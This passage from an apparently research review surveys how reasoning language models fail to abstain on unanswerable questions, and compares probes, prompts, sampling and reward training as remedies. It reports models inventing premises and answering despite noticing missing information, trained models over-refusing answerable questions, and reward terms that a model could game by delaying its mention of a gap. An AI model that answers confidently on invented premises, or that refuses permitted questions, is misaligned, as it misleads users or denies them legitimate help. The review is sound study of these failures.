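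The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a number was missing, and most of them abstained less than the ordinary models. The exception was o1, which shows that long reasoning does not always make abstention worse.

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern persists in some newer ones. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that more reasoning did not reliably help models push back on nonsense questions. In several model families, more reasoning made the models push back less.

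A model can also pick up this habit from a few examples. When Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it wrote longer responses and abstained less on the word problems. They suspect the habit starts with training that rewards correct answers without limiting the length of the reasoning.

In 83% to 100% of the traces from four open reasoning models, the model expressed doubt that the word problem could be solved, usually within the first few steps. It then often reread the question, guessed what the user meant and doubted its own guesses. However, expressing doubt is weak evidence that a model noticed missing information, because it may also briefly doubt a problem with nothing missing.

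In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning traces recognised that information was missing, and found much lower rates. They used altered mathematics problems and four sets from AbstentionBench, including the medical questions in MediQ. Qwen3-30B recognised that information was missing in 53% of cases and abstained in 21%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figures were 45% and 19%.

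In a manual check of 200 abstentions, all mentioned the missing information. So for every 100 flawed questions, Qwen3-30B abstained on about 21, noticed the problem but answered anyway on 32, and never mentioned the problem on 47. The middle group looks like a routing failure that is visible in the model's own writing. Even if the model had abstained whenever it noticed the problem, it would still have answered nearly half of the flawed questions.

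### Invented premises and endless reconsideration

Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied how five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters fail on SUM. Their prompt told the models to use only the information provided, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem could not be solved. Each response could run to 10,000 tokens. The researchers sorted the responses into three outcomes:

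- **Abstention.** One problem asks for the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, with the definition of ⊗ removed. A model pointed this out and declined.
- **An invented premise.** The model supplied the missing detail and gave a definite answer. In a problem about buying an appliance from a television advertisement, a model assumed a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentions.
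- **Endless reconsideration.** The model reached the token limit without answering. In another trace for the ⊗ problem, the model considered that information might be missing, wondered whether the operation was associative, and kept returning to the same sentence.

| Model | Abstained | Invented a premise | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
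| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.9% | 25.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% |

In every model, failures to finish were more common than invented premises. Unfinished traces waste time and money but do not give the user a false answer, and some might have ended in abstention under a higher limit.

Some of the invented premises may come from problems the model has memorized. Many of the competition problems behind SUM are widely published, so a model may fill the gap with something close to the original. Gu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a geometry question doesn't specify how three points are chosen. An untrained model assumed the standard setup and began calculating, with little uncertainty about each next token. A signal based on the model's confidence would probably miss this kind of error.

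*Answering the Wrong Question* proposes Trace Inversion, a way to catch invented premises using only the reasoning trace, without confidence or hidden states. The method reconstructs the question that the model most likely answered. If this differs from the user's question, the model should probably have abstained. In the appliance example, the reconstructed question would include a $9.99 charge that the user never mentioned. The method seems less suited to detecting endless reconsideration, because a trace that keeps quoting the user's question should yield a reconstruction that matches it.

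### Interrupting the trace

Liu and colleagues tested whether the failing models had recognised the flaw by interrupting their reasoning and making them answer immediately each time. They interrupted the endless traces wherever the word "wait" appeared, and the traces with an invented premise at paragraph breaks.

When interrupted, models could abstain correctly in more than half of the endless traces and in a smaller but notable share of the traces that ended with an invented premise. The latter share was higher in larger models.

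The test probably overstates how firmly the models had recognised the flaw, because it seems to count the flaw as recognised if the model abstains at even one pause. A model with an independent 5% chance of replying "I don't know" at each pause would do so at least once in 64% of traces with 20 pauses (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Because a model might say "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked it at each pause to explain why the question was unanswerable. Models that later failed often gave the correct explanation. This is better evidence that they understood the flaw, since a vague complaint would not match the reference explanation. But asking why a question is unanswerable suggests that it is, so a model may then find a missing quantity that it had not noticed on its own. Asking whether the problem can be solved, and including solvable problems, would avoid this hint.

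Other measurements suggest that recognition was weaker in the failing traces. In these traces, the models replied "I don't know" at fewer of the pauses, and with lower confidence, than in traces that ended in abstention. This fits a routing failure caused by a weak signal.

### Probing the trace

Liu and colleagues also trained probes to predict answerability during the reasoning. These probes could use the whole trace so far, rather than only the prompt.

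They took 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems from SUM and sampled the activations at 1,000 tokens from each trace. The activations were the output of a layer's attention heads, before the model adds it to the hidden state. They gave every token the label of its problem and trained a linear classifier for each layer. To score a new trace, they averaged the classifier's probabilities over all the tokens so far and called the problem unanswerable if the average was above 0.5.

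Accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning progressed and was above 0.8 by the end of the trace for most models. Over complete traces, the AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP, which the probes had not seen in training.

The rise suggests that reasoning adds information about whether a problem has an answer. But by the end of the reasoning, that information may also be in the text. If a model has written that the problem lacks a definition of ⊗, a probe needs only to detect that statement. A classifier given only the text of the trace would show how much the activations add, but Liu and colleagues do not report one. The distinction matters more for the claim that the model has hidden knowledge than for monitoring, which can use either source.

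### A monitor that interrupts the model

The researchers then used the probe to trigger an intervention while the model was reasoning. The method works as follows:

1. The software divides the reasoning into segments at words such as "wait".
2. At the end of each segment, the probe estimates the probability that the problem is unanswerable.
3. If this exceeds a threshold (0.6 for SUM and 0.5 for UMWP), the software adds an instruction to the trace. It warns that the problem may lack information, forbids unstated assumptions, and orders the model to stop and reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything missing.
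4. The software cuts the reasoning short and asks for the final answer.

| Model | SUM: abstained | SUM: correct on answerable | UMWP: abstained | UMWP: correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9% | 62.0 → 60.9% | 30.7 → 54.7% | 77.7 → 77.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9% | 69.7 → 67.3% | 47.7 → 77.3% | 90.3 → 90.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3% | 70.4 → 68.0% | 49.7 → 60.3% | 90.0 → 89.7% |
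| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3% | 60.9 → 61.6% | 80.0 → 87.3% | 94.3 → 93.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2% | 66.6 → 65.0% | 82.3 → 92.7% | 94.3 → 92.5% |

The method greatly increased abstention and only slightly reduced accuracy. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on SUM, accuracy fell from 62.0% to 60.9%, a difference of three of the 284 answerable problems. This model also mostly abstained for the right reason, since it correctly explained the flaw in 53.2% of all the unanswerable problems.

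Gains were smaller for the Qwen3 models, mainly because they had fewer failures to correct. On SUM, the method fixed 52% to 67% of each model's failures, with no clear difference between weaker and stronger models.

Much of the benefit came from the added instruction. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the instruction alone raised abstention on SUM to 43.3%. Cutting the reasoning short without the instruction raised abstention only to 26.1%. It also made invented premises more common, because a model that has to answer at once may make one up.

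To test the probe's contribution, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler trigger. The software paused the reasoning, asked for an answer, and added the instruction if the model replied "I don't know". On SUM, the probe produced more abstentions in all five models, with the largest difference in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (73.9% against 41.6%). On UMWP, the probe was barely ahead for Qwen3-14B, and the simpler trigger produced more abstentions for Qwen3-8B (91.3% against 87.3%). But in those two models, the simpler trigger lowered accuracy on answerable problems by 2 to 4 points more than the probe did.

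The probe is therefore a useful trigger, at least on problems like those in its training data. The experiment does not show that the system needs a trigger, because the researchers did not try giving the same instruction on every problem.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can change a model's training instead of monitoring it. In reinforcement finetuning, a model attempts many problems and a program rewards its correct answers. Shi and colleagues used this method to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. All four abstained less often afterwards. On UMWP, the abstention rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%.

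They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model on those only if it replied "I don't know". The table compares ordinary finetuning with this mixture. The first three result columns show abstention, and the last two show accuracy on answerable math problems.

| Model | UMWP | SUM | SelfAware | GSM8K | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81% | 1 → 73% | 1 → 94% | 90 → 88% | 55 → 47% |
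| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85% | 2 → 90% | 9 → 99% | 90 → 85% | 57 → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79% | 0 → 75% | 1 → 70% | 83 → 79% | 15 → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4% | 0 → 1% | 16 → 35% | 80 → 80% | 57 → 47% |

The mixture raised the three larger models' abstention rates above their levels before finetuning, by a wide margin for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on mathematics when 10% of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable, but abstained on about 90% of unanswerable questions when the share was 30%. In other models, larger shares reduced accuracy on answerable problems. When half of the problems in the mixture were unanswerable, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

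The high scores on SelfAware do not establish that abstention generalises from mathematics to questions that nobody can answer. The test used only the unanswerable half of that dataset, and all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than mathematics would therefore score 100%.

The reward itself encourages some over-abstention. Let s be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can tell about it, and p the chance that the model would answer correctly if an answer exists. Answering earns (1 − s) × p on average, and abstaining earns s. Abstaining is therefore better when

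s > p / (1 + p)

If the model would solve the answerable version 90% of the time, it should abstain once s, the probability that the problem is unanswerable, passes 47%. If it would solve that version only 10% of the time, the threshold falls to 9%, so it should abstain even when the problem probably has an answer. Under ordinary finetuning, s is always zero and abstaining is never rewarded, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

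Gu and colleagues subtract a point when the model declines an answerable problem. Abstaining then earns 2s − 1 on average, and the threshold becomes (1 + p) / (2 + p). The thresholds for the same two problems are then 66% and 52%, so the model has less reason to decline a problem just because it is hard.

### Judging the question before solving it

Gu and colleagues' main method, Judge-Then-Solve, also controls when the model decides whether a question is answerable. The model must first list what it knows and what it would need, then give its verdict. If the verdict is "unanswerable", it must stop reasoning and abstain. The researchers taught the format with 1,091 examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct outcomes and final responses that matched the verdict.

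The table compares this with an untrained model, a prompt to check for missing information first, and reinforcement learning without the format.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: noticed | Abstained | Correct on answerable | Qwen3-30B: noticed | Abstained | Correct on answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.3% | 18.6% | 91.8% | 52.9% | 21.1% | 97.5% |
| Prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 89.1% | 72.8% | 65.8% | 94.0% |
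| Reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 90.3% | 69.4% | 63.6% | 96.1% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 93.4% |

After this training, both models abstained almost every time they noticed a problem, partly because the format leaves no room to keep reasoning after a verdict of "unanswerable". The improvement in noticing problems is more informative, and it was large only for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Qwen3-30B noticed no more problems than it did with the prompt, and still missed about 27% of the flawed questions.

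After training, responses to flawed questions became much shorter, with Qwen3-30B's average falling from 2,839 tokens to 343. But the trained models also declined 5% to 8% of the answerable questions, whereas the untrained ones answered all of them.

Learning to abstain doesn't necessarily make a model worse at mathematics. The researchers tested the models trained without the format on 450 hard answerable problems, with eight attempts at each. Qwen3-30B solved two more problems than before training, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved five more. These gains could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of harm.

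### Rewarding models for stopping in time

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that their reasoning models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then kept writing. The researchers designed a reward, called SURE, that penalises this extra reasoning:

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × c − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

Here c is 1 if the model handles the question correctly and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. A second language model finds this sentence. If there isn't one, the last term is zero. Four possible responses to an unanswerable question would earn the following rewards:

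| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, stops at sentence 12 and abstains | 0.92 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and abstains | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap and invents an answer | 0.50 |
| Mentions the gap in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and invents an answer | 0.13 |

One possible weakness is that a model that will invent an answer gets more reward if it doesn't mention the missing information. A model could also raise its reward by mentioning the gap later, but the researchers found that the models mostly shortened their reasoning traces instead.

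The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all came from AbstentionBench and QuestBench. On average, SURE raised abstention by 14.7 percentage points and shortened reasoning traces by 44%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Penalising length alone produced shorter traces but lowered accuracy by 9 points.

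On AbstentionBench questions that are subjective or have false premises, the 4-billion-parameter models abstained on 46% before training, 61% with SURE, and 73% with a reward for correct outcomes alone. But the outcome-only reward lowered accuracy on the corresponding answerable questions from 64% to 56%, while accuracy with SURE was 66%.

### SURE against the probe

Tsvilodub and colleagues also compared SURE with Liu and colleagues' monitor. They trained new probes for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 2,000 questions from their own training data and tested each system on 1,000 others.

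| System | Correct abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with the prompt | 0.794 | Not reported |
| The same, with the probe and intervention | 0.792 | 0.333 |
| Model trained with SURE | 0.834 | 0.184 |

The probe method did not raise the untrained model's abstention rate, probably because the prompt used for all three systems already included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop reasoning and abstain as soon as the model found a gap. The intervention adds nearly the same instruction partway through the trace, so it would have had little further effect.

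Suppose a model can recognise the flaw in 80 of 100 unanswerable questions but abstains on only 30 by default. A probe that detects this recognition can trigger an instruction that gets the model to abstain on up to 50 more. If a good prompt already gets it to abstain on 79, the probe can add only one. For the other 20, the model has to recognise more flaws, which training might achieve but a reminder usually won't.

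Liu and colleagues' prompts also told the models to make no assumptions and allowed "I don't know", but they did not open with a warning or tell the models to settle the matter first. That difference may be important. Gu and colleagues' prompt tripled Qwen3-30B's abstention rate without any training or probe.

The prompt may not explain the whole result. The new probes had to cover all the kinds of unanswerable question in AbstentionBench, whereas the original ones were trained on mathematics problems alone. The test questions also came from the same collection as SURE's training questions, which favours SURE. Even so, if about 60% of the test questions were unanswerable, as in the training data, SURE correctly abstained on only roughly 24 more of them than the untrained model did.

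The probe's more serious problem is over-abstention. With the intervention, the model declined a third of the questions it should have answered, although Liu and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy on mathematics. Without the untrained model's rate, it is unclear how many of these refusals came from the prompt and how many from the probe. Either way, the probe did not offset them by detecting more unanswerable questions.

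## How do probes compare with prompting, sampling and training?

A probe requires access to a model's hidden states, which most customers of commercial models don't have. Without that access, a user can still tell the model to abstain, ask how confident it is, or compare its answers to repeated versions of the same question. Some services also reveal the probabilities of the words the model chose. A developer can instead train the model to say "I don't know". Researchers developed most of these methods to predict wrong answers, and one that does this well may still miss questions that have no answer.

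### Asking the model

The simplest method is to instruct the model to abstain when a question has no justified answer. This adds a sentence or two to the prompt and needs no training data. It can work very well when the answer is missing from a passage. In tests by Slobodkin and colleagues, a short hint brought the models' performance close to that of probes on two of three datasets.

Sometimes the instruction to abstain has almost no effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes tests in which frontier models answered standard benchmark questions after being explicitly invited to abstain and warned of severe penalties for errors. They typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. Some tests used a penalty of 100 points, which makes guessing worthwhile only above 99% confidence if a correct answer earns 1 point. These questions had answers,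 so any uncertainty the models failed to act on was about their own accuracy, not about whether the questions were answerable.

An instruction to point out false premises can also make a model dispute sound ones. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Llama 3.1 8B answered 240 Reddit questions from CREPE, half of which had false premises. With an ordinary prompt, it openly disputed none of the false premises. When instructed to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one answer, it wrongly said that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5 7B disputed 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones, so the instruction made it dispute more premises without making it better at picking out the false ones.

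Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two influential versions of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(True) is the probability that a proposed answer is true, and P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question at all. They trained models to estimate P(IK), but later researchers often just ask a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two replies. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) computes P(True) this way:

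P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. P(IK) should be the better of the two for unanswerable questions, because a model that answers as if a false premise were true may well also rate that answer as true.

Stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks try only one wording. In some models, high stated confidence may also mainly indicate that the model is ready to answer, rather than that it is right. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites experiments by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later answer or abstain than of whether it was right. It also cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular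 to a probe for accuracy.

### Token probabilities and semantic entropy

Token probabilities provide a confidence score without running the model again. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A developer can average the log-probabilities of the tokens the model chose, or measure how spread out the probabilities were at each step. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one token has all the probability.

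Scores based on token probabilities mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that is sure about the capital of France may still hesitate between "Paris" and "It's Paris". The scores can also show too little uncertainty to be useful. According to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), small models often give answers of two to five tokens, each with a probability above 0.999, even when they are wrong. In its example, a model with 0.5 billion parameters chose option D with a token entropy of zero, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. A token with a probability above 0.999 would come up in nearly every sample, so the two measurements probably used different settings, which may explain some of the contrast.

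Sampling methods ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and compare the answers. The simplest score is the share of answers that match the most common one. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026), a check of this kind used eight model calls and about 6.5 times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the idea by comparing meanings:

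1. Sample several answers to the question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all differ. Unlike simple agreement, it also depends on whether the answers outside the largest group match one another. If six answers match, agreement is 60% whatever the other four are, but semantic entropy is 0.67 if those four match one another and 1.23 if they are all different.

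The full version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, but counting answers works about as well and doesn't require those probabilities. The grouping step can separate answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues report that, for a question about the launch of a television service, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and so treated the model as uncertain.

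### Answers that agree on an invention

The table applies the method to four questions, with made-up but plausible samples.

| Question | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | 10 | 0 | Answer |
| How many points do Samanta, Mark and Eric have in total? (Eric's score is missing, and the model assumes 6 every time) | 10 | 0 | Ask for Eric's score |
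| What is 48,317 × 9,264? (answered without any working) | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | Calculate step by step, then answer |
| Name an animal that lives in the desert. | Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | Answer |

If Eric has 6 points, Mark has 9 and Samanta has 17. The total is 32, which the model answers ten times. A threshold of 1 would flag the multiplication and desert animal questions but let the model answer the points question, which is the only unanswerable one.

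*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often samples agree on flawed programming tasks. The study used 378 short Python tasks, each in an ambiguous, an incomplete and a contradictory version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every version, and the researchers compared the programs' behavior on test inputs. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. With 25 programs, the range was still 24% to 62%.

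Agreement does no harm if the programs do what the user meant. But on 23% to 55% of the flawed tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the original task's tests. This also happened on some of the original tasks. One task was to find the maximum value in a list of mixed numbers and text. Claude consistently returned the largest number, but the tests checked for the largest integer.

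This is a serious problem for systems that ask for clarification only when samples differ. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a system with GPT-4.1-mini. The system returned a wrong program without asking any questions on 23% of the ambiguous tasks, 32% of the incomplete ones and 50% of the contradictory ones.

More samples help, but they become expensive. If k samples all agree, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a different result is below ε when

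k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1%, this requires about 300 samples. The researchers estimate that running all 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost $1.30 with one sample per task, about $13 with ten and $391 with 300. Even 300 samples would show only that the model is consistent.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect "confabulations", which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so they change with the random seed. They left out the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 because in practice these do not cause confabulations. The method's best-known results therefore do not show that it detects missing information.

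Later training may make the problem worse. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when they are uncertain. Probes would not solve the problem. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states without repeated sampling, which saves most of the computation, but if the model invents the same score for Eric every time, even a perfect probe would predict zero entropy.

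### Valid answers that differ

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of mistake using 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. A response to the third question counted as correct only if it asked for clarification.

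One study compared 16 confidence scores in five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. It measured how much a system's accuracy improves as it rejects its least confident responses, scaled so that 1 means the score ranks responses perfectly and 0 means it does no better than random rejection.

| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer, mixed with questions that lack a detail |
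|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Every method did worse on the harder mixtures, for opposite reasons. When a question has several good answers, uncertainty can be high even if the model knows them all. With N equally good answers, a well-informed model may give each a probability of 1/N, so the negative log-probability of any one is ln N, which rises with N. When a question was missing a detail, however, the models almost always picked one interpretation and answered it confidently, with less uncertainty than on clear questions that they got wrong.

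Stated confidence varied most between models. It was the best method for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B when a detail was missing. Some models can therefore report a missing detail when asked about their confidence, even though they seldom ask the user for it.

One remedy is to detect ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a question about how many levels a video game has, to which both 256 and 21 are defensible answers. An error predictor trained on semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of a wrong answer. Adding an ambiguity classifier improved error prediction, even when the system already combined every uncertainty score.

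*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes comparing the possible meanings of a question instead of the answers to it. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may have the same answer whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, so comparing answers would miss the ambiguity. This approach might also help with questions that leave out a necessary quantity, because having a model list the possible readings of the points problem may reveal that each one requires a score for Eric.

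### Training a model to say "I don't know"

R-Tuning (2023) sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, and trains the model to express uncertainty about those it gets wrong. Most recent successors use reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Suppose a model gives eight responses to a question: two correct, four wrong and two "I don't know". If only correct answers earn a point, the average is 0.25. The abstentions and errors both fall 0.25 below it, so training discourages them equally. If errors lose a point and abstentions score zero, the average is −0.25. The abstentions are now 0.25 above average and the errors 0.75 below. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that, as expected, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the first reward but persisted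 under the second.

The size of the reward for abstaining controls how often the model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) uses the reward size in the same way for a model that can stop and abstain at any point in its reasoning.

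If the reward for abstaining is too high, the model may decline nearly everything. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with a reward of r for a correct answer and b for "I don't know". A model with success rate p gets an average reward of p × r by answering, so it should keep answering as long as p × r is greater than b. Before training, this model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so with r = 1, b should be below about 0.70. In runs where b was far enough above the limit, the model ended up answering at most 20% of the test problems, although every problem had an answer and it could originally solve most of them. No run with b below the limit collapsed in this way.

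A reward that looks sensible for each question can still cause this collapse. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why. Suppose a model would be right on 90% of one half of its questions and 30% of the other half, and an error loses 3 points. It should answer whenever it is more than 75% confident. The expected scores per question are:

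| Policy | Easier half | Harder half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.6 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easier half | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last policy is best. But if the model doesn't yet distinguish the two halves well when it decides whether to answer, training makes it less likely to answer questions from either half, because answering loses points on average.

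The model may then get stuck abstaining. If it answers with probability a, the training signal for this decision is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% but only about 0.001 when a is 0.1%. Developers usually also penalise a model for drifting from its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the corrective effect of this penalty weakens by the same factor. In their test, the reward made a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could still solve, within ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began answering again.

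Some versions of GRPO also change the penalty's effect by dividing each response's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. If only one of G responses attempts an answer and the rest abstain, that response's scaled advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of the penalty's size. A penalty of 4.5 points, which should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, then works like a penalty of 1 point, with a threshold of 50%.

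Che and colleagues propose making the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c. The model receives a score of 1 − (Y − c)² for its report, where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a reward for being correct. A model that is right 70% of the time maximizes its expected score for the report by giving c = 0.7. After training, the developer chooses the confidence below which the model abstains. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration while the model answered more questions. To cover unanswerable questions, the developer would need to include them in training and count every definite answer as wrong.

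Users also can't tell from a low confidence score what information is missing. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) address this in *Abstain-R1* by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter model both for abstaining and for correctly identifying the missing information. On unanswerable questions, the model became competitive with much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1.

### Direct comparisons on wrong answers

The best method for predicting errors depends on whether the errors are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and dataset, mostly factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for a probe on the model's final hidden state. The probe did worse when trained on questions from other datasets, whereas semantic entropy needs no training questions.

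*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the reverse for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy with five samples reached 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. Models often repeat the same misconception across samples, so the answers vary too little to reveal the error. The same problem arises when a model invents the same premise every time.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, compared probes with alternatives that use little compute and ones that use a lot. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The probe reads hidden states from all four rounds. The main test used logic questions whose correct answer was "True", "False" or "Unknown", so the probe predicted errors on questions that had answers.

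In the first comparison, the probe read each response up to its final-answer line, and the baseline used surface features of the same text, such as length and token probabilities. When the system kept the 70% of answers that seemed most reliable, accuracy was 88.4% with surface features alone and 92.6% with hidden states added, or about 50 versus 32 errors among 430 accepted answers. But an audit of a large part of the data found that 56% of responses already contained the correct conclusion before the final-answer line, so the probe was often evaluating an answer the model had already given.

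A stricter probe read only the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated an answer. It predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities. Much of this advantage came from recognising hard questions. On a second set, a baseline that included facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, did about as well as the hidden states. To hold difficulty constant, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and the probe still ranked the correct one higher in 74% of pairs. But a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well.

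Kirin then gave the baseline information from four finished answers per question, including their agreement, length and token probabilities. Adding the early probe did not measurably improve this baseline. The probe is faster, however, because it can give a warning after 48 tokens of one response, whereas measuring agreement requires several complete responses. The probe also kept some ability to detect errors when all four answers agreed (AUROC 0.69), where agreement cannot reveal them, although this figure is based on only 36 errors.

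### Direct comparisons on unanswerable questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* provides the closest comparison on questions that a model should not answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the paper's five models.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE (false premises) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the answer's token probabilities | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer, P(IK) | 0.61 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
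| Asking whether its answer is true, P(True) | Not reported | 0.54 to 0.58 |
| Asking it to check the premise | Not reported | 0.43 to 0.67 |
| Classifier that sees only the question's words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.69 to 0.73 |

The probe did best on both datasets. Its lead on SelfAware is hard to interpret because a question's wording alone is a strong clue to whether it can be answered. CREPE is a fairer test, and the probe beat the best prompt there by a modest margin.

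Token probabilities were poor at detecting unanswerable questions, even though they predicted errors on SelfAware's answerable questions quite well, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence was much higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but about the same for wrong answers and answers to unanswerable questions. A threshold strict enough to stop most answers to unanswerable questions would therefore also block many correct answers.

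Probes do not always outperform other methods. On questions about invented countries, Gemma's token probabilities scored 0.90, compared with 0.76 for a probe trained on SelfAware. The model seems to be less certain when a question contains an unfamiliar name. Sadeghi and Becker found that first-token entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones better than a probe did, but the probe did better once the comparison included questions that the model declined.

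On questions about passages, the directions that Lavi and colleagues found usually worked better than telling the model to abstain, and training worked slightly better than a probe in the comparison by Tsvilodub and colleagues.

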